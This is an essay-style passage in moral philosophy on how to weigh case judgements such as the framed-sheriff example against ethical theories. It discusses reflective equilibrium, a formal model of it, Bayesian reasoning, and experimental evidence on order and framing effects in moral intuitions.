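According to rule utilitarianism, an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most happiness, and those rules surely forbid framing people. Smart called this "rule worship", because if happiness is the whole point of a rule, it is hard to see why anyone should keep it when he knows that breaking it would do more good. The rules could include an exception for cases where a riot is otherwise certain and the framing would stay secret, but with enough such exceptions the theory would recommend the same acts as ordinary utilitarianism. Brad Hooker and other defenders answer that we have to count the effort of teaching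 a rule and the harm done when people misapply it. Sheriffs who had learned the exception would use it too often, so the best rules leave it out.

That answer deals fairly well with the sheriff case. McCloskey also objected that an unjust system of punishment might be the most useful one, and rule utilitarianism would then endorse it. This counterexample concerns an institution rather than a single act, and people may find it harder to be sure of the facts about an institution.

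A cruder revision would be "produce the most happiness, unless you are a sheriff facing a riot". DeGrazia and Millum call such amendments ad hoc, because they remove the awkward case and yield almost no new verdicts to test. Rule utilitarianism is not ad hoc in this sense, since it has implications for promises, taxes and much else. DeGrazia and Millum also warn against preferring a vague theory merely because it has fewer known counterexamples, which applies to Ross's list of duties.

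### Explaining the judgement away

Hare left utilitarianism unchanged and offered an explanation of why people recoil from its verdict. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, we follow simple principles we learned as children, such as "never punish the innocent", because we seldom have the time, knowledge or impartiality to calculate results. At the critical level, someone with unlimited knowledge and no bias, whom Hare called the archangel, would choose the act with the best consequences. The archangel would also choose which simple principles the rest of us should learn.

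The archangel would want sheriffs to find framing people unthinkable, since a sheriff who is willing to consider it will do far more harm than good over his career. Good utilitarian training would therefore produce the same revulsion that McCloskey's readers feel. Hare concluded that this revulsion is weak evidence about what is right in a case so unlike those the training was designed for.

The explanation shows only that we would judge as we do if utilitarianism were true. We would probably judge the same way if framing an innocent man were simply wrong. So Hare may have removed a piece of evidence against utilitarianism, but he has not given us evidence for it. Butler had used much the same idea in his remarks on God and conscience. Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could live with this idea. A sheriff who regards his own horror as a useful device is already becoming detached from it,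 and may soon stop feeling it.

### Accepting the verdict

Smart accepted that the sheriff should frame the man if the facts are as described. When McCloskey wrote that Smart was "happy" to adopt this solution, Smart protested that he was not happy about it at all. He hoped that such a case was only a logical possibility. He added that we would be right to fear a man who could bring himself to frame someone, because a person that tough would be dangerous in ordinary life, even if he acted rightly in this case.

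Smart's general response to these conflicts was "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness". He found the utilitarian principle more convincing than any reaction to a particular case. His position is consistent, but the principle appeals to him because it seems right when he reflects on it, and McCloskey's judgement appeals to other people for the same sort of reason, so Smart needs some ground for trusting one and not the other.

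### Suspending belief

A person who finds the principle and the judgement about equally convincing may decline to choose between them. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, sets out a sceptic's argument for doing this much more widely. It starts from an example by the philosopher Peter Singer. You pass a shallow pond in which a child is drowning, and you can save her at the cost of muddy clothes and a missed lecture. Most people believe three things:

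- It would be seriously wrong to leave the child in the pond.
- It is not seriously wrong to give nothing to famine relief.
- How conspicuous someone's suffering is makes no difference to whether you must help.

Peter Unger argued that people judge the pond and the famine differently because one is more conspicuous. If he is right, the three beliefs conflict. Singer and Unger give up the second and conclude that failing to donate nearly everything you own is comparable to murder. The sceptic replies that this is no more plausible than giving up one of the others, so we should withhold judgement. He adds that if such conflicts are common, we should stop relying on moral intuitions even where they agree.

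It is easier to suspend belief about a theory than about what to do. The sheriff has to decide by tonight whether to plant the evidence. He can refuse without deciding whether utilitarianism is true, provided that he is surer that he should refuse than he is of any theory that implies he should not.

### Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave the name "reflective equilibrium" to a way of deciding between such responses. He distinguished two forms. In narrow reflective equilibrium, you look for principles that fit the judgements you already have, and change those judgements only to smooth out irregularities. Someone who starts with ordinary views about the sheriff, promises and gratitude would probably end up with something like Ross's list.

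In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, you also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and any relevant psychology, economics or metaphysics. That would include Smart's and Hare's arguments, which might change your mind. Rawls called even our firmest convictions "provisional fixed points". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody could examine every principle and argument, so the wide form is an ideal that people can only approach.

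The philosopher Norman Daniels added a condition to prevent circular support. A background theory strengthens a principle only if the theory has some support of its own. If you defend the rule against punishing the innocent by a theory that persons are inviolable, and your only reason for this theory is the sheriff case, you have counted the same evidence twice.

Rawls tried to give such support with his best-known thought experiment, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. Any of them might turn out to be the framed man, so Rawls thought they would reject utilitarianism. Someone who finds this a fair way to choose principles has a reason against utilitarianism that does not depend on McCloskey's story. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment and concluded that people in that position would choose to maximise average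 happiness.

Richard Brandt objected that nobody has shown why our confidence in a judgement should make it credible. A coherent set of beliefs can still be fiction. Defenders answer that the wide form of the method subjects every belief to a great deal of criticism, and that surviving it counts at least somewhat in a belief's favour. Singer complained that the method is then "close to vacuous", because its defenders respond to any objection by adding it to the things to consider. T. M. Scanlon largely agreed, but pointed out that the method does prevent anyone from declaring in advance that a whole class of judgements is justified or worthless.

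### A formal model

Descriptions of reflective equilibrium rarely specify how far a person should revise a judgement to fit a principle. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) presents a model that a computer can run. In the model, a topic is a fixed set of sentences and their negations, with fixed logical relations between them. A person has commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. The model scores the commitments and theory together on three measures, where *N* is the number of sentences, not counting negations.

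- **Account** is 1 − (*a*/*N*)². To get *a*, add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the person has no view.
- **Systematicity** is 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *c* is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
- **Faithfulness** is 1 − (*f*/*N*)², where *f* is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed.

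The total score is a weighted average. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues gave account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.1. The person first picks the theory that scores highest with her current commitments, then the commitments that score highest with that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything. The score never falls, and the process always ends.

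One of their examples has seven sentences, which they label with letters. The following content fits its logical structure. Two of the sentences are rival theories. One is utilitarianism, and the other is a strict theory of rights, on which nobody may knowingly harm an innocent person for any reason and anyone who does so owes an apology. A person begins with no view on either theory but accepts the other five sentences.

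| Initial commitment | Utilitarianism | Strict rights |
|---|---|---|
| The victim of a deliberate injury is always owed an apology | leaves open | implies |
| The sheriff must not frame the man | contradicts | implies |
| You must not beat up a stranger for fun | implies | implies |
| You should turn the trolley towards the one | implies | contradicts |
| You should share your lunch with a starving stranger | implies | leaves open |

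Utilitarianism alone scores about 0.952 with these commitments. Adding the sentence about apologies as a second principle raises the score to 0.970, the best available. Strict rights with the sentence about lunch scores the same, so the computer chooses between them at random. If it chooses utilitarianism, the person then brings her commitments into line with her theory, including by agreeing that the sheriff should frame the man, and the score rises to 0.987. The principle about apologies accounts only for the commitment to that same sentence, so dropping the principle makes the theory simpler and raises the score to 0.991. Dropping the commitment as well gives 0.992, and nothing improves on that.

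She has bitten the bullet, but if chance had broken the tie the other way, she would have adopted strict rights and refused to turn the trolley. If she had opposed turning the trolley from the start, there would have been no tie, and she would have ended with strict rights and given up the commitment to share her lunch. In this model, whether a person keeps the judgement about the sheriff depends on what else they believe.

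It also depends on the weights, which here strongly favour a simple theory and give little credit for loyalty to one's original views. Beisbart and colleagues use this to answer the complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, since the weights can be set to make it as conservative as one likes. But this doesn't settle which weights are right, which is most of what Smart and McCloskey disagree about. The model also counts all commitments equally, so it can't reflect that a person is much surer about the sheriff than about apologies. Its designers say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add. They also describe it as a model of narrow reflective equilibrium.

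They ran the process from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95 per cent of the runs it reached the highest score possible from that starting point. In 75 per cent of those runs, or about 71 per cent of the total, the theory also implied all the person's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 per cent and 65 per cent. These results show that the method can be stated consistently and often works as its defenders describe, but not that it leads to true theories, because nothing in the model represents moral truth.

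Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants over a much wider range of settings. They drew no general conclusion about how well the variants perform because the results depended so heavily on factors such as the number of sentences and the weights. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model to study whole communities. They found it surprisingly difficult to get people to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though each person was guaranteed to reach one.

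### How much one conflict should count

We can also think about the sheriff case in terms of probability. A true theory can conflict with our judgement about a case only if we have misjudged the case or derived the wrong verdict from the theory. So a conflict is less likely if the theory is true than if it is false, and we can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far a conflict should lower our confidence in the theory. The numbers below are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones.

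Suppose you think a theory is as likely to be true as false. You expect a given test case to produce a conflict with probability 0.2 if the theory is true and 0.8 if it is false. If the conflict occurs, the probability that the theory is true becomes

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

A second conflict, independent of the first, lowers it to 0.04 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.06.

Smart's response looks more reasonable on this account than it does at first. If he begins with a confidence of 0.95 in utilitarianism, one conflict lowers it only to about 0.83. A second would lower it to 0.54 and a third to 0.23, so he can comfortably keep his theory after one conflict but not after several. Hare's explanation concerns the probability of a conflict given that utilitarianism is true. If a utilitarian upbringing would make us condemn the sheriff anyway, that probability may be close to 0.8 as well,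 and the conflict is then almost no evidence against the theory.

The calculation for several conflicts assumes that they are independent. Replacing the sheriff with Foot's judge doesn't add a second piece of evidence of the same strength, because whatever misled us about one would probably mislead us about the other. Huemer illustrates the strength of independent agreement with a detective who questions six witnesses to a robbery separately. Two of them give the same licence number for the getaway car, and the other four give four different numbers. The detective can be fairly sure of the number that two witnesses gave, even though most of the witnesses are wrong, because the two are very unlikely to have agreed by chance. Huemer thinks we could likewise identify true moral intuitions by how well they fit together, even if most intuitions were false. But people who grew up in the same society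 are more like witnesses who have talked to one another, which weakens the comparison.

### What searching does

Philosophers usually keep inventing cases until they find one that conflicts with the theory, which makes the conflict weaker evidence against it. Suppose that 5 per cent of our case judgements are mistaken, independently of one another, and that a mistaken judgement always conflicts with a true theory. The chance that 50 cases produce no conflict with a true theory is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. So a critic who tests a true theory on 50 cases has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one false counterexample.

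If the critic reports only that she found a conflict, we learn very little. Even if a false theory were certain to produce one, our confidence in the theory would fall only from 0.5 to 0.48. We learn far more if she also reports how many cases she tried. Suppose that a false theory would conflict with 20 per cent of our judgements. Exactly one conflict in 50 cases would then favour the theory by more than 1,000 to 1, while ten conflicts would count against it by about the same margin.

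These figures wrongly treat cases as random draws. McCloskey, for example, designed his case to test utilitarianism where it looked weakest. How sure we are of the judgement also matters. Even if the average error rate is 5 per cent, the rate may be far lower for judgements that almost everyone holds firmly after reflection, and a single conflict with one of those can still be serious. But philosophers rarely publish the cases in which a theory agreed with their own judgement, so readers tend to see the conflicts without knowing how many cases were tried.

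### Principles against cases

On Scanlon's level playing field, a judgement about the sheriff case has the same standing as a principle about happiness. Singer thinks such judgements shouldn't have equal standing. He argued in 2005 that we recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge because our ancestors long lived with violence at close quarters, whereas nobody could kill by throwing a switch until a century or two ago. He saw no moral importance in how long a method of killing has existed. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), Unger used a long series of cases to argue that our reactions follow rules nobody would defend. For example, we treat setting a still object in motion as much harder to justify than speeding up a moving one.

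Huemer points out that both men rely on intuitions too, such as the intuition that distance and conspicuousness don't matter. He therefore looks for reasons to trust some intuitions more than others. Evidence that an intuition comes from a bias takes away our reason to rely on it, though it doesn't show that the intuition is false. He thinks that emotion, culture and evolution mostly affect judgements about particular cases and fairly specific kinds of act, such as adultery, because our ancestors did little abstract reasoning and no society trains its children to add up value.

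Very general principles have the weakness that people accept them with only typical cases in mind. Huemer's example is the claim that if one event causes another, the second would not have happened without the first. This seems obvious until you imagine two assassins who fire at the same man, where the first bullet to arrive kills him and the other would have killed him a moment later. Principles of middling generality, such as "adultery is wrong", have both weaknesses.

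He trusts formal principles most. These limit how our evaluations can fit together, but don't themselves imply that anything is good or bad. One such principle is that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. He uses it to raise a difficulty for the view that we may not harm one person to give someone else a slightly greater benefit. Suppose one act costs Ann 1 unit of welfare and gives Bob 2, and another costs Bob 1 and gives Ann 2. On that view each act may be wrong, and if each is, the principle implies that doing both is wrong. This is hard to believe, because doing both leaves Ann and Bob each 1 unit better off.

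But the formal principle seems open to a simple counterexample. Two drugs would each kill a patient if given alone but would cure him if given together, so it is wrong to give either alone and right to give both. The drug case doesn't refute Huemer's more careful version, which requires that B be wrong *given that you do A*. Still, a principle of the kind he trusts most had to be corrected because of a case. On the careful version, a defender of rights can say that the second act is permissible once you have decided on the first, because Bob is better off overall. Huemer claims only that the puzzle shows how a revision of common-sense morality could be justified, and he leaves these replies for later work.

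Kamm gives judgements about cases much more authority. She thinks we should not dismiss one as a mistake merely because it conflicts with a simple principle that explains some of the others, since a more complicated principle may explain them all. She also objects that Singer's pond and a distant famine differ in too many ways to show whether distance matters. In her own pair of cases, you alone can save a drowning child by putting $500 into a machine that works the rescue equipment. The child is close to you in one case and far away in the other. Kamm finds the duty stronger when the child is near, and concludes that distance may matter. Singer would reply that this difference in judgement is a bias, and that her cases only measure it more accurately.

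In *Intuitions about Cases and Principles*, Galan Tames (2018) defends the level playing field between cases and principles on more general grounds, arguing that we should give some credence to whatever seems plausible to us, that cases and principles can seem equally plausible, and that we have no reason at the outset to think judgements about cases are systematically unreliable. Equal treatment is therefore a sensible starting point, though evidence about particular judgements can later overturn it.

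Huemer suggests checking whether an intuition is widely shared, whether it fits with many others, and whether it favours the person who has it, her society or her chances of reproducing. The judgement against framing an innocent man does fairly well on these tests. Someone who reads about the sheriff gains nothing by condemning him, and the judgement still seems right when Foot replaces the official with a private person. It does arouse strong feelings, which Huemer counts as a warning sign. The utilitarian principle arouses hardly any, but its appeal may come partly from the examples that first come to mind, in which making people happier doesn't require framing anyone.

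## How reliable judgements about cases are

In 1996 the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron asked people how immoral it was for a man named Nick to lie while selling his 1984 Mazda. Nick knows that a defect makes a third of that year's cars break down at about 50,000 miles, and his has done 40,000. When Kathy asks him which year's cars have the defect, he says 1983. People judged the lie three times, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who heard about the stranger first, 88 per cent thought it worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger, compared with 66 per cent of those who heard about the friend first.

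The order of the stories does not affect whether it is worse to cheat a friend, so if the question has an answer, some of these people got it wrong. Experiments like this can reveal mistakes even when nobody has settled the right answer. Psychologists call influences like the order of the stories framing effects. Demaree-Cotton (2014) gathered the results of seven studies of these effects, including this one, in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*

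### Order and wording

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half the participants read versions worded in terms of killing and half read versions worded in terms of saving. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced people's choices. For example, more people would turn a runaway trolley when the choice was described as saving the five than when it was described as killing the one. A second study found that the order of the dilemmas mattered in a series made up of a single kind of dilemma but had no major effect in two other series.

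Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, found that order affects only judgements of acts that people normally accept, and only when the case comes straight after one in which they rejected the act. People who have just condemned pushing a man off a footbridge are less willing to throw the switch, but approving the switch first doesn't make them more willing to push the man. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, found that context also affects judgements about Thomson's loop, where the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the side track. The table gives results from these two experiments and from one by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008).

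| Judgement | Most acceptable case first | Least acceptable case first | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| You may throw the switch | 94% | 78% | Lanteri and colleagues |
| You may push the man | 46% | 48% | Lanteri and colleagues |
| You may not turn the trolley onto the loop | 34% | 56% | Liao and colleagues |
| You should not throw the switch | 32% | 68% | Wiegmann and colleagues |
| You should not push the man | 76% | 80% | Wiegmann and colleagues |

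The largest shift, 36 points, comes from an experiment with only 25 people in each order, so its exact size is doubtful. The rows about pushing show that a judgement can be stable without being widely shared. Order made no significant difference in either experiment, but in one of them people were almost evenly divided.

Thomson presented the loop to readers who had already seen the switch. The philosopher Michael Otsuka suggested in 2008 that philosophers' opinions might have been different if they had first seen a looping case alongside the footbridge. He showed students the footbridge and then a version of it with a loop, and most of those who gave an opinion rejected killing the one person in both. Otsuka recalled this in a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012). Schwitzgebel replied that he and a colleague had taken a preliminary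 look at published papers and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's final view.

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, and that we therefore need independent support before relying on one. Demaree-Cotton replies that this depends on how large the effects are. In the Mazda experiment the figures differ by 22 points, so she estimates that 78 per cent of people would have given the same answer in either order. Across the statistically significant effects she collected, the average was 80 per cent. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unjustified belief is one with a 45 per cent chance of being false. Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think that 80 per cent is enough for some initial justification, though she admits that her intuition about this isn't strong.

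Her estimate measures only the net change. Suppose that in the other order 30 people in 100 would switch from yes to no and 8 from no to yes. The number saying yes would fall by 22, but 38 people would have changed their answers. To count everyone who changes, experimenters have to put both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did so for four types of framing effect and took their results to strengthen the evidence against reliability. Consistency is also a fairly low standard for reliability, because people can give the same wrong answer both times.

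### Professional philosophers

According to the expertise defence, we can learn little about philosophers from the mistakes of untrained people, because philosophers think about such cases for a living. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, point out that the defence needs philosophers' judgements to be better than other people's, not just different. They tested both groups on Williams's story of Jim and the captive villagers. Among non-philosophers, 53 per cent thought that Jim was obliged to shoot one villager, but only 19 per cent thought so when the story was about "you". Philosophers' judgements shifted almost as much, but in the opposite direction, from 9 per cent for Jim to 36 per cent for "you".

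Demaree-Cotton doubts that this change is morally irrelevant. You know more about your own motives and abilities than about Jim's, and you might reasonably take them into account. Her objection doesn't apply to the order of presentation. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave a switch case and a footbridge case to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. When the switch came first, 54 per cent of the philosophers rated the two acts as equally good or bad. When the footbridge came first, 73 per cent did. The corresponding figures were 55 and 71 per cent for the other academics, and 53 and 68 per cent for the people outside universities.

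Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the experiment in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. They tried several ways to remove the effect of order. They asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These people took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case against 49, but order influenced them just as much. Across both groups, 24 per cent rated the switch and the footbridge equally when the switch came first, and 45 per cent when it came second.

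Specialising in ethics did not help either. The figure rose from 26 to 56 per cent among professors who specialised in ethics and from 42 to 52 per cent among the other philosophers, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem gave no more stable judgements than the rest.

The same study included a well-known puzzle about risk. A disease will kill 800 people unless you act. One programme will save 200 of them, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Only 32 per cent of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, but 79 per cent did when the same options were described by how many would die. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that some of this difference might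 be reasonable, if people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". But then the wording should have had the same effect whatever people had seen beforehand, and it had less effect when they had just seen a similar puzzle worded the other way.

The evidence that the order of cases affects which principles philosophers endorse is weaker. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw the switch first later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, against 46 per cent of those who saw the footbridge first. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophical skill in such cases consists less in applying principles than in choosing them afterwards to justify a reaction. In the larger study, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference that is not significant and runs the other way. A few of the conditions had changed, so this doesn't refute the 2012 result, but I wouldn't rely on it.

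Regina Rini found it puzzling that order affects philosophers' judgements about cases. Peter Singer, for example, doesn't need to work out what he thinks about drowning children each time someone asks. If philosophers were remembering their settled views, order should make no difference. She suggested that those affected might never have formed a view, or might know that their views were unsettled and so avoid building theories on them. The 2015 result for people who reported stable opinions counts against the second suggestion, though Rini doubts that philosophers will readily admit to having unstable opinions.

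Other biases also survive training. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, report that experts on free will show a bias linked to personality. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous), remark that the expertise defence may only have delayed the challenge to philosophers' judgements. When they tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases, the ethicists had a slight advantage in some cases and none in others.

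The defence therefore fails as a claim about individual philosophers' first reactions. A better version would appeal to the scrutiny a judgement receives when people teach it, publish it and argue about it for years. An experiment that takes a few minutes can't test that process. But philosophers have scrutinised the loop case in this way for four decades and still disagree about it.

### Agreement across countries

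Awad and colleagues (2020) put the switch, the loop and the footbridge to 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, more people approved of throwing the switch than of using the loop, and more approved of the loop than of pushing the man. If judgements about cases only reflected upbringing, we would expect them to differ widely between societies. The level of approval did vary, and people were more willing to sacrifice someone in countries where it is easier to leave old relationships and form new ones. The participants had found the survey on a website, so they were probably younger and better educated than other people in their countries.

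Joshua Knobe, one of the founders of experimental philosophy, reviewed many studies of this kind and reached the conclusion stated in his title, *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021). Some early studies, including a famous one about the concept of knowledge, had reported cultural differences that other researchers did not find when they repeated the experiments.

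This is compatible with the effects of order, because the ranking of the three trolley cases is much the same everywhere, while the point at which people stop approving varies with the country and with what they have just read. Arguments that rely on a difference between two cases therefore have better support than arguments that require one act to be definitely permissible. Even so, the order experiments show that people can fail to see the difference when the harsher case comes first.

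### Personal force

A judgement can be stable and universal and still depend on something morally irrelevant. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene argues that this is partly true of judgements about the footbridge case. In experiments published in 2009, he and his colleagues found that people object much more to pushing the man than to using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Greene attributes the difference to personal force, which a person uses when the force of their muscles acts directly on the victim. He compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick emotional responses that work well in familiar situations, and he thinks the aversion to pushing people is one of them.

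1. People condemn pushing the man partly because it involves personal force.
2. Personal force makes no moral difference in itself.
3. So, to that extent, we should discount the judgement.

The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the second step is a moral judgement reached by reflection rather than experiment, and that the argument rests entirely on it. Brain scans and surveys can show that people respond to personal force, but not that they shouldn't. A defender of the footbridge judgement could reply that laying hands on someone is a distinctive way of wronging him. Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise. He thinks this one is hard to deny, and that the science is still useful because it shows which features people respond to without noticing.

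I think Greene has the stronger case here. In the 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether harming one person to help several is better, worse or the same when the harm is personal and face-to-face. About six philosophers in ten said it was the same, and at most 16 per cent said it was worse. Few of them, then, would defend giving weight to personal force, although their reactions seem to depend on it. But Berker's point still limits what Greene can prove. The experiment does not support the theory that only the number of deaths matters, because the premise that personal force is morally irrelevant came from the same kind of moral reflection that utilitarians ask us to distrust.

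The study also allows a rough estimate of how much the footbridge judgement depends on personal force. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people gave throwing the switch an average of 3.7, dropping the man through a trapdoor 4.5, and pushing him 5.3. Removing the push therefore halves the gap between the footbridge and the switch. The remaining half could reflect the use of the man's body as the means of saving the five. Anyone who agrees with Greene should therefore think the footbridge a weaker counterexample than it first appears, but still one with some force. However, the average for dropping the man is only slightly worse than neutral, which is 4 on this scale.

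In 2022 a team led by Bence Bago repeated Greene's experiments in 45 countries and found the effect of personal force in every cultural group. If the effect is a bias, a judgement may be common around the world because people everywhere make the same mistake.

### Evolutionary debunking

Evolutionary debunking arguments cite natural selection, rather than personal force, as the reason to doubt our moral judgements. Suppose we believe we owe more to our own children than to strangers only because ancestors who felt that way left more descendants. They would have felt that way whether or not the belief was true. The belief then has no connection with the moral facts, and it would be a coincidence if it were right. Sharon Street, who gave an influential version of the argument in 2006, compared relying on such beliefs to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your course.

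Her argument covers nearly all our evaluative beliefs, including the belief that pain is bad. Guy Kahane has pointed out that this makes it poorly suited to supporting one moral theory against another. A utilitarian who uses it to dismiss the judgement against pushing the man must also explain why selection didn't produce his conviction that happiness matters. If the argument undermines both, it doesn't help to decide between them. Singer's argument about violence at close quarters is more selective, but it assumes that closeness has no moral importance, so it faces the same reply as Greene's.

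Some moral realists answer that the coincidence between our evolved values and the moral truth isn't so surprising. If survival is generally good, then creatures whose values helped them survive will tend to value good things. Street replies that this assumes a moral belief of the kind in question. The realists can fairly ask what else they could start from, since nobody could check our eyesight without trusting some of what we see. But the analogy is imperfect, because instruments can confirm what we see.

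Street concluded that we should give up moral realism. If values depend on our attitudes, it doesn't matter that natural selection helped to shape those attitudes, just as it doesn't matter that it gave us our taste for sugar. On that view, the debunking argument doesn't undermine counterexamples.

### Machery's case for suspending judgement

Edouard Machery, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, draws a broader conclusion in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). He argues that the experiments point to a fault in the cases themselves. Philosophers' cases tend to describe situations that people rarely or never meet. They separate things that go together in everyday life, such as doing violence to someone and making matters worse, and they add vivid but irrelevant details. Machery thinks these features make judgement unreliable, and that untested cases usually share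 them. He concludes that we should suspend judgement about such cases, and about theories that depend on them, while continuing to trust our judgement in ordinary life.

Machery assumes that philosophers who use a case as evidence treat the person judging it as a reliable indicator of the truth. Maynes (2021), in *The Method(s) of Cases*, compares this with taking an umbrella because a meteorologist forecasts rain. We can check a meteorologist's record against the weather, but we have no independent record of the moral facts to check a philosopher's judgements against. Maynes argues that cases also have other uses. A person's reaction to a case may be evidence about her psychology, or the case may simply help her understand a claim or see what she is already committed to.

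Socrates' question about the borrowed weapons fits this last description, since Cephalus only had to recognise that he didn't accept his own definition. Machery's doubts do little to weaken that sort of argument, but they are a more serious problem for anyone who thinks the case reveals a fact about justice.

If Machery is right, moral philosophy loses many of its most useful cases, because a good counterexample often separates things that usually occur together. That is a drawback of his view, but not evidence against it. The Mazda case seems to me a better objection. Selling a used car is ordinary, yet order changed people's judgements by 22 points, as much as in the loop case. So either strangeness isn't the main reason judgements about philosophical cases are unreliable, or many ordinary judgements are unreliable in the same way, and Machery does not want to give those up.

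### Whether philosophers use intuitions as evidence

Some philosophers think that all of this criticism misses its target. In *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012), Herman Cappelen argued that philosophers don't rely on intuitions at all. When they make a claim about a case they generally give reasons for it, and he thinks the word "intuitive" adds nothing. Herok (2023), in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, defends a more careful version of this view for ethics. He distinguishes two arguments that are easy to confuse:

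- You should not plug into the experience machine, so experience is not all that matters.
- It is intuitive that you should not plug in, so you should not plug in, so experience is not all that matters.

Herok thinks moral philosophers give arguments of the first kind. The premise happens to be intuitive, but the philosophers don't offer its intuitiveness as a reason to believe it. He allows that an intuition can be evidence on other questions. If many people's first impulse is to refuse the machine, for example, that is evidence against the psychological theory that pleasure is all that motivates us.

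This is a plausible account of what philosophers write. Nozick gave three reasons for staying out of the experience machine, and Foot spent most of her article looking for reasons to distinguish the judge from the driver. A judgement that comes with reasons is easier to assess, because someone who doubts it can examine the reasons instead of comparing reactions.

The experiments are relevant even if the author never mentioned an intuition. Readers still have to accept a premise such as "you should not plug in to the experience machine", or the reasons for it. If their acceptance depends on what they read a minute earlier, they have grounds to be less confident.

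### How far to discount a judgement

The figures on order give a rough minimum for how many people judge a case wrongly. Suppose that a case has one right answer and that people are equally likely to meet it in either order. In Lanteri's experiment, 6 per cent of people rejected throwing the switch in one order and 22 per cent in the other, so an average of 14 per cent were wrong if throwing it is permissible, and 86 per cent if it isn't. Either way, at least 14 per cent were wrong. The same calculation gives a minimum of 45 per cent for the loop. For pushing the man, the minimum is 47 per cent from Lanteri's figures and 22 per cent from Wiegmann's.

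We can use these error rates to calculate how much a single conflict should lower your confidence in a theory. Suppose you think that the theory is as likely to be true as false, that its verdict on this case will be wrong if the theory is false, and that your judgement has the same chance of error whichever answer is right. If your judgement conflicts with the theory, your confidence in the theory should fall from 0.5 to your error rate. An error rate of 5 per cent lowers it to 0.05, which is close to a refutation. An error rate of 45 per cent lowers it only to 0.45, so the conflict is very weak evidence against the theory.

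These error rates describe people who had a minute or two to think. Your own considered judgement may be better, but the 2015 study gives nobody much reason to assume so, and a shared bias could make the true error rate higher. The calculation also shows that disagreement between people indicates more error than order effects do. Order moved the average answer about pushing by only two points in Lanteri's experiment, but if people are almost evenly divided, nearly half of them must be wrong.

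Thomson's loop does badly on this method, and her argument that a rule against using people is too strict loses most of its force. Kamm's turntable and grenade probably do worse, since many readers can't find the difference she sees between them. The footbridge retains some force against utilitarianism, though less than its fame suggests. Claims that two cases are morally equivalent, such as Rachels's about his drowning cases, should also carry less weight. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether snatching a life vest from someone who is drowning is as bad as failing to offer him one. Among philosophers, 38 per cent of those who saw the snatching first said it was, compared with 25 per cent of those who saw it second.

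Judgements about the crash on the way to lunch, the mad friend's weapons and the framing of an innocent man are more secure. These experiments didn't test them, but Demaree-Cotton notes that outside ethics, framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong attitudes or a personal stake. Hardly anyone would drive past a dying man to keep a lunch appointment, whatever order they heard the story in. Even if 2 per cent of people would, the case would still refute an absolute rule about promises. The framed man is a better case against utilitarianism than the man on the footbridge, because people object to framing him even though the judge or sheriff need not lay a hand on him.

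Judgements about whether a feature matters may also be steadier than judgements about what to do. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* reports a series of experiments that shift the burden of proof onto those who say that framing distorts such judgements, though the experiments do not show that the judgements are immune. Ross's promises and Butler's evenly matched competitors require only judgements of this sort, about whether a promise or a past kindness counts for anything.

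## Far-fetched cases and overfitted theories

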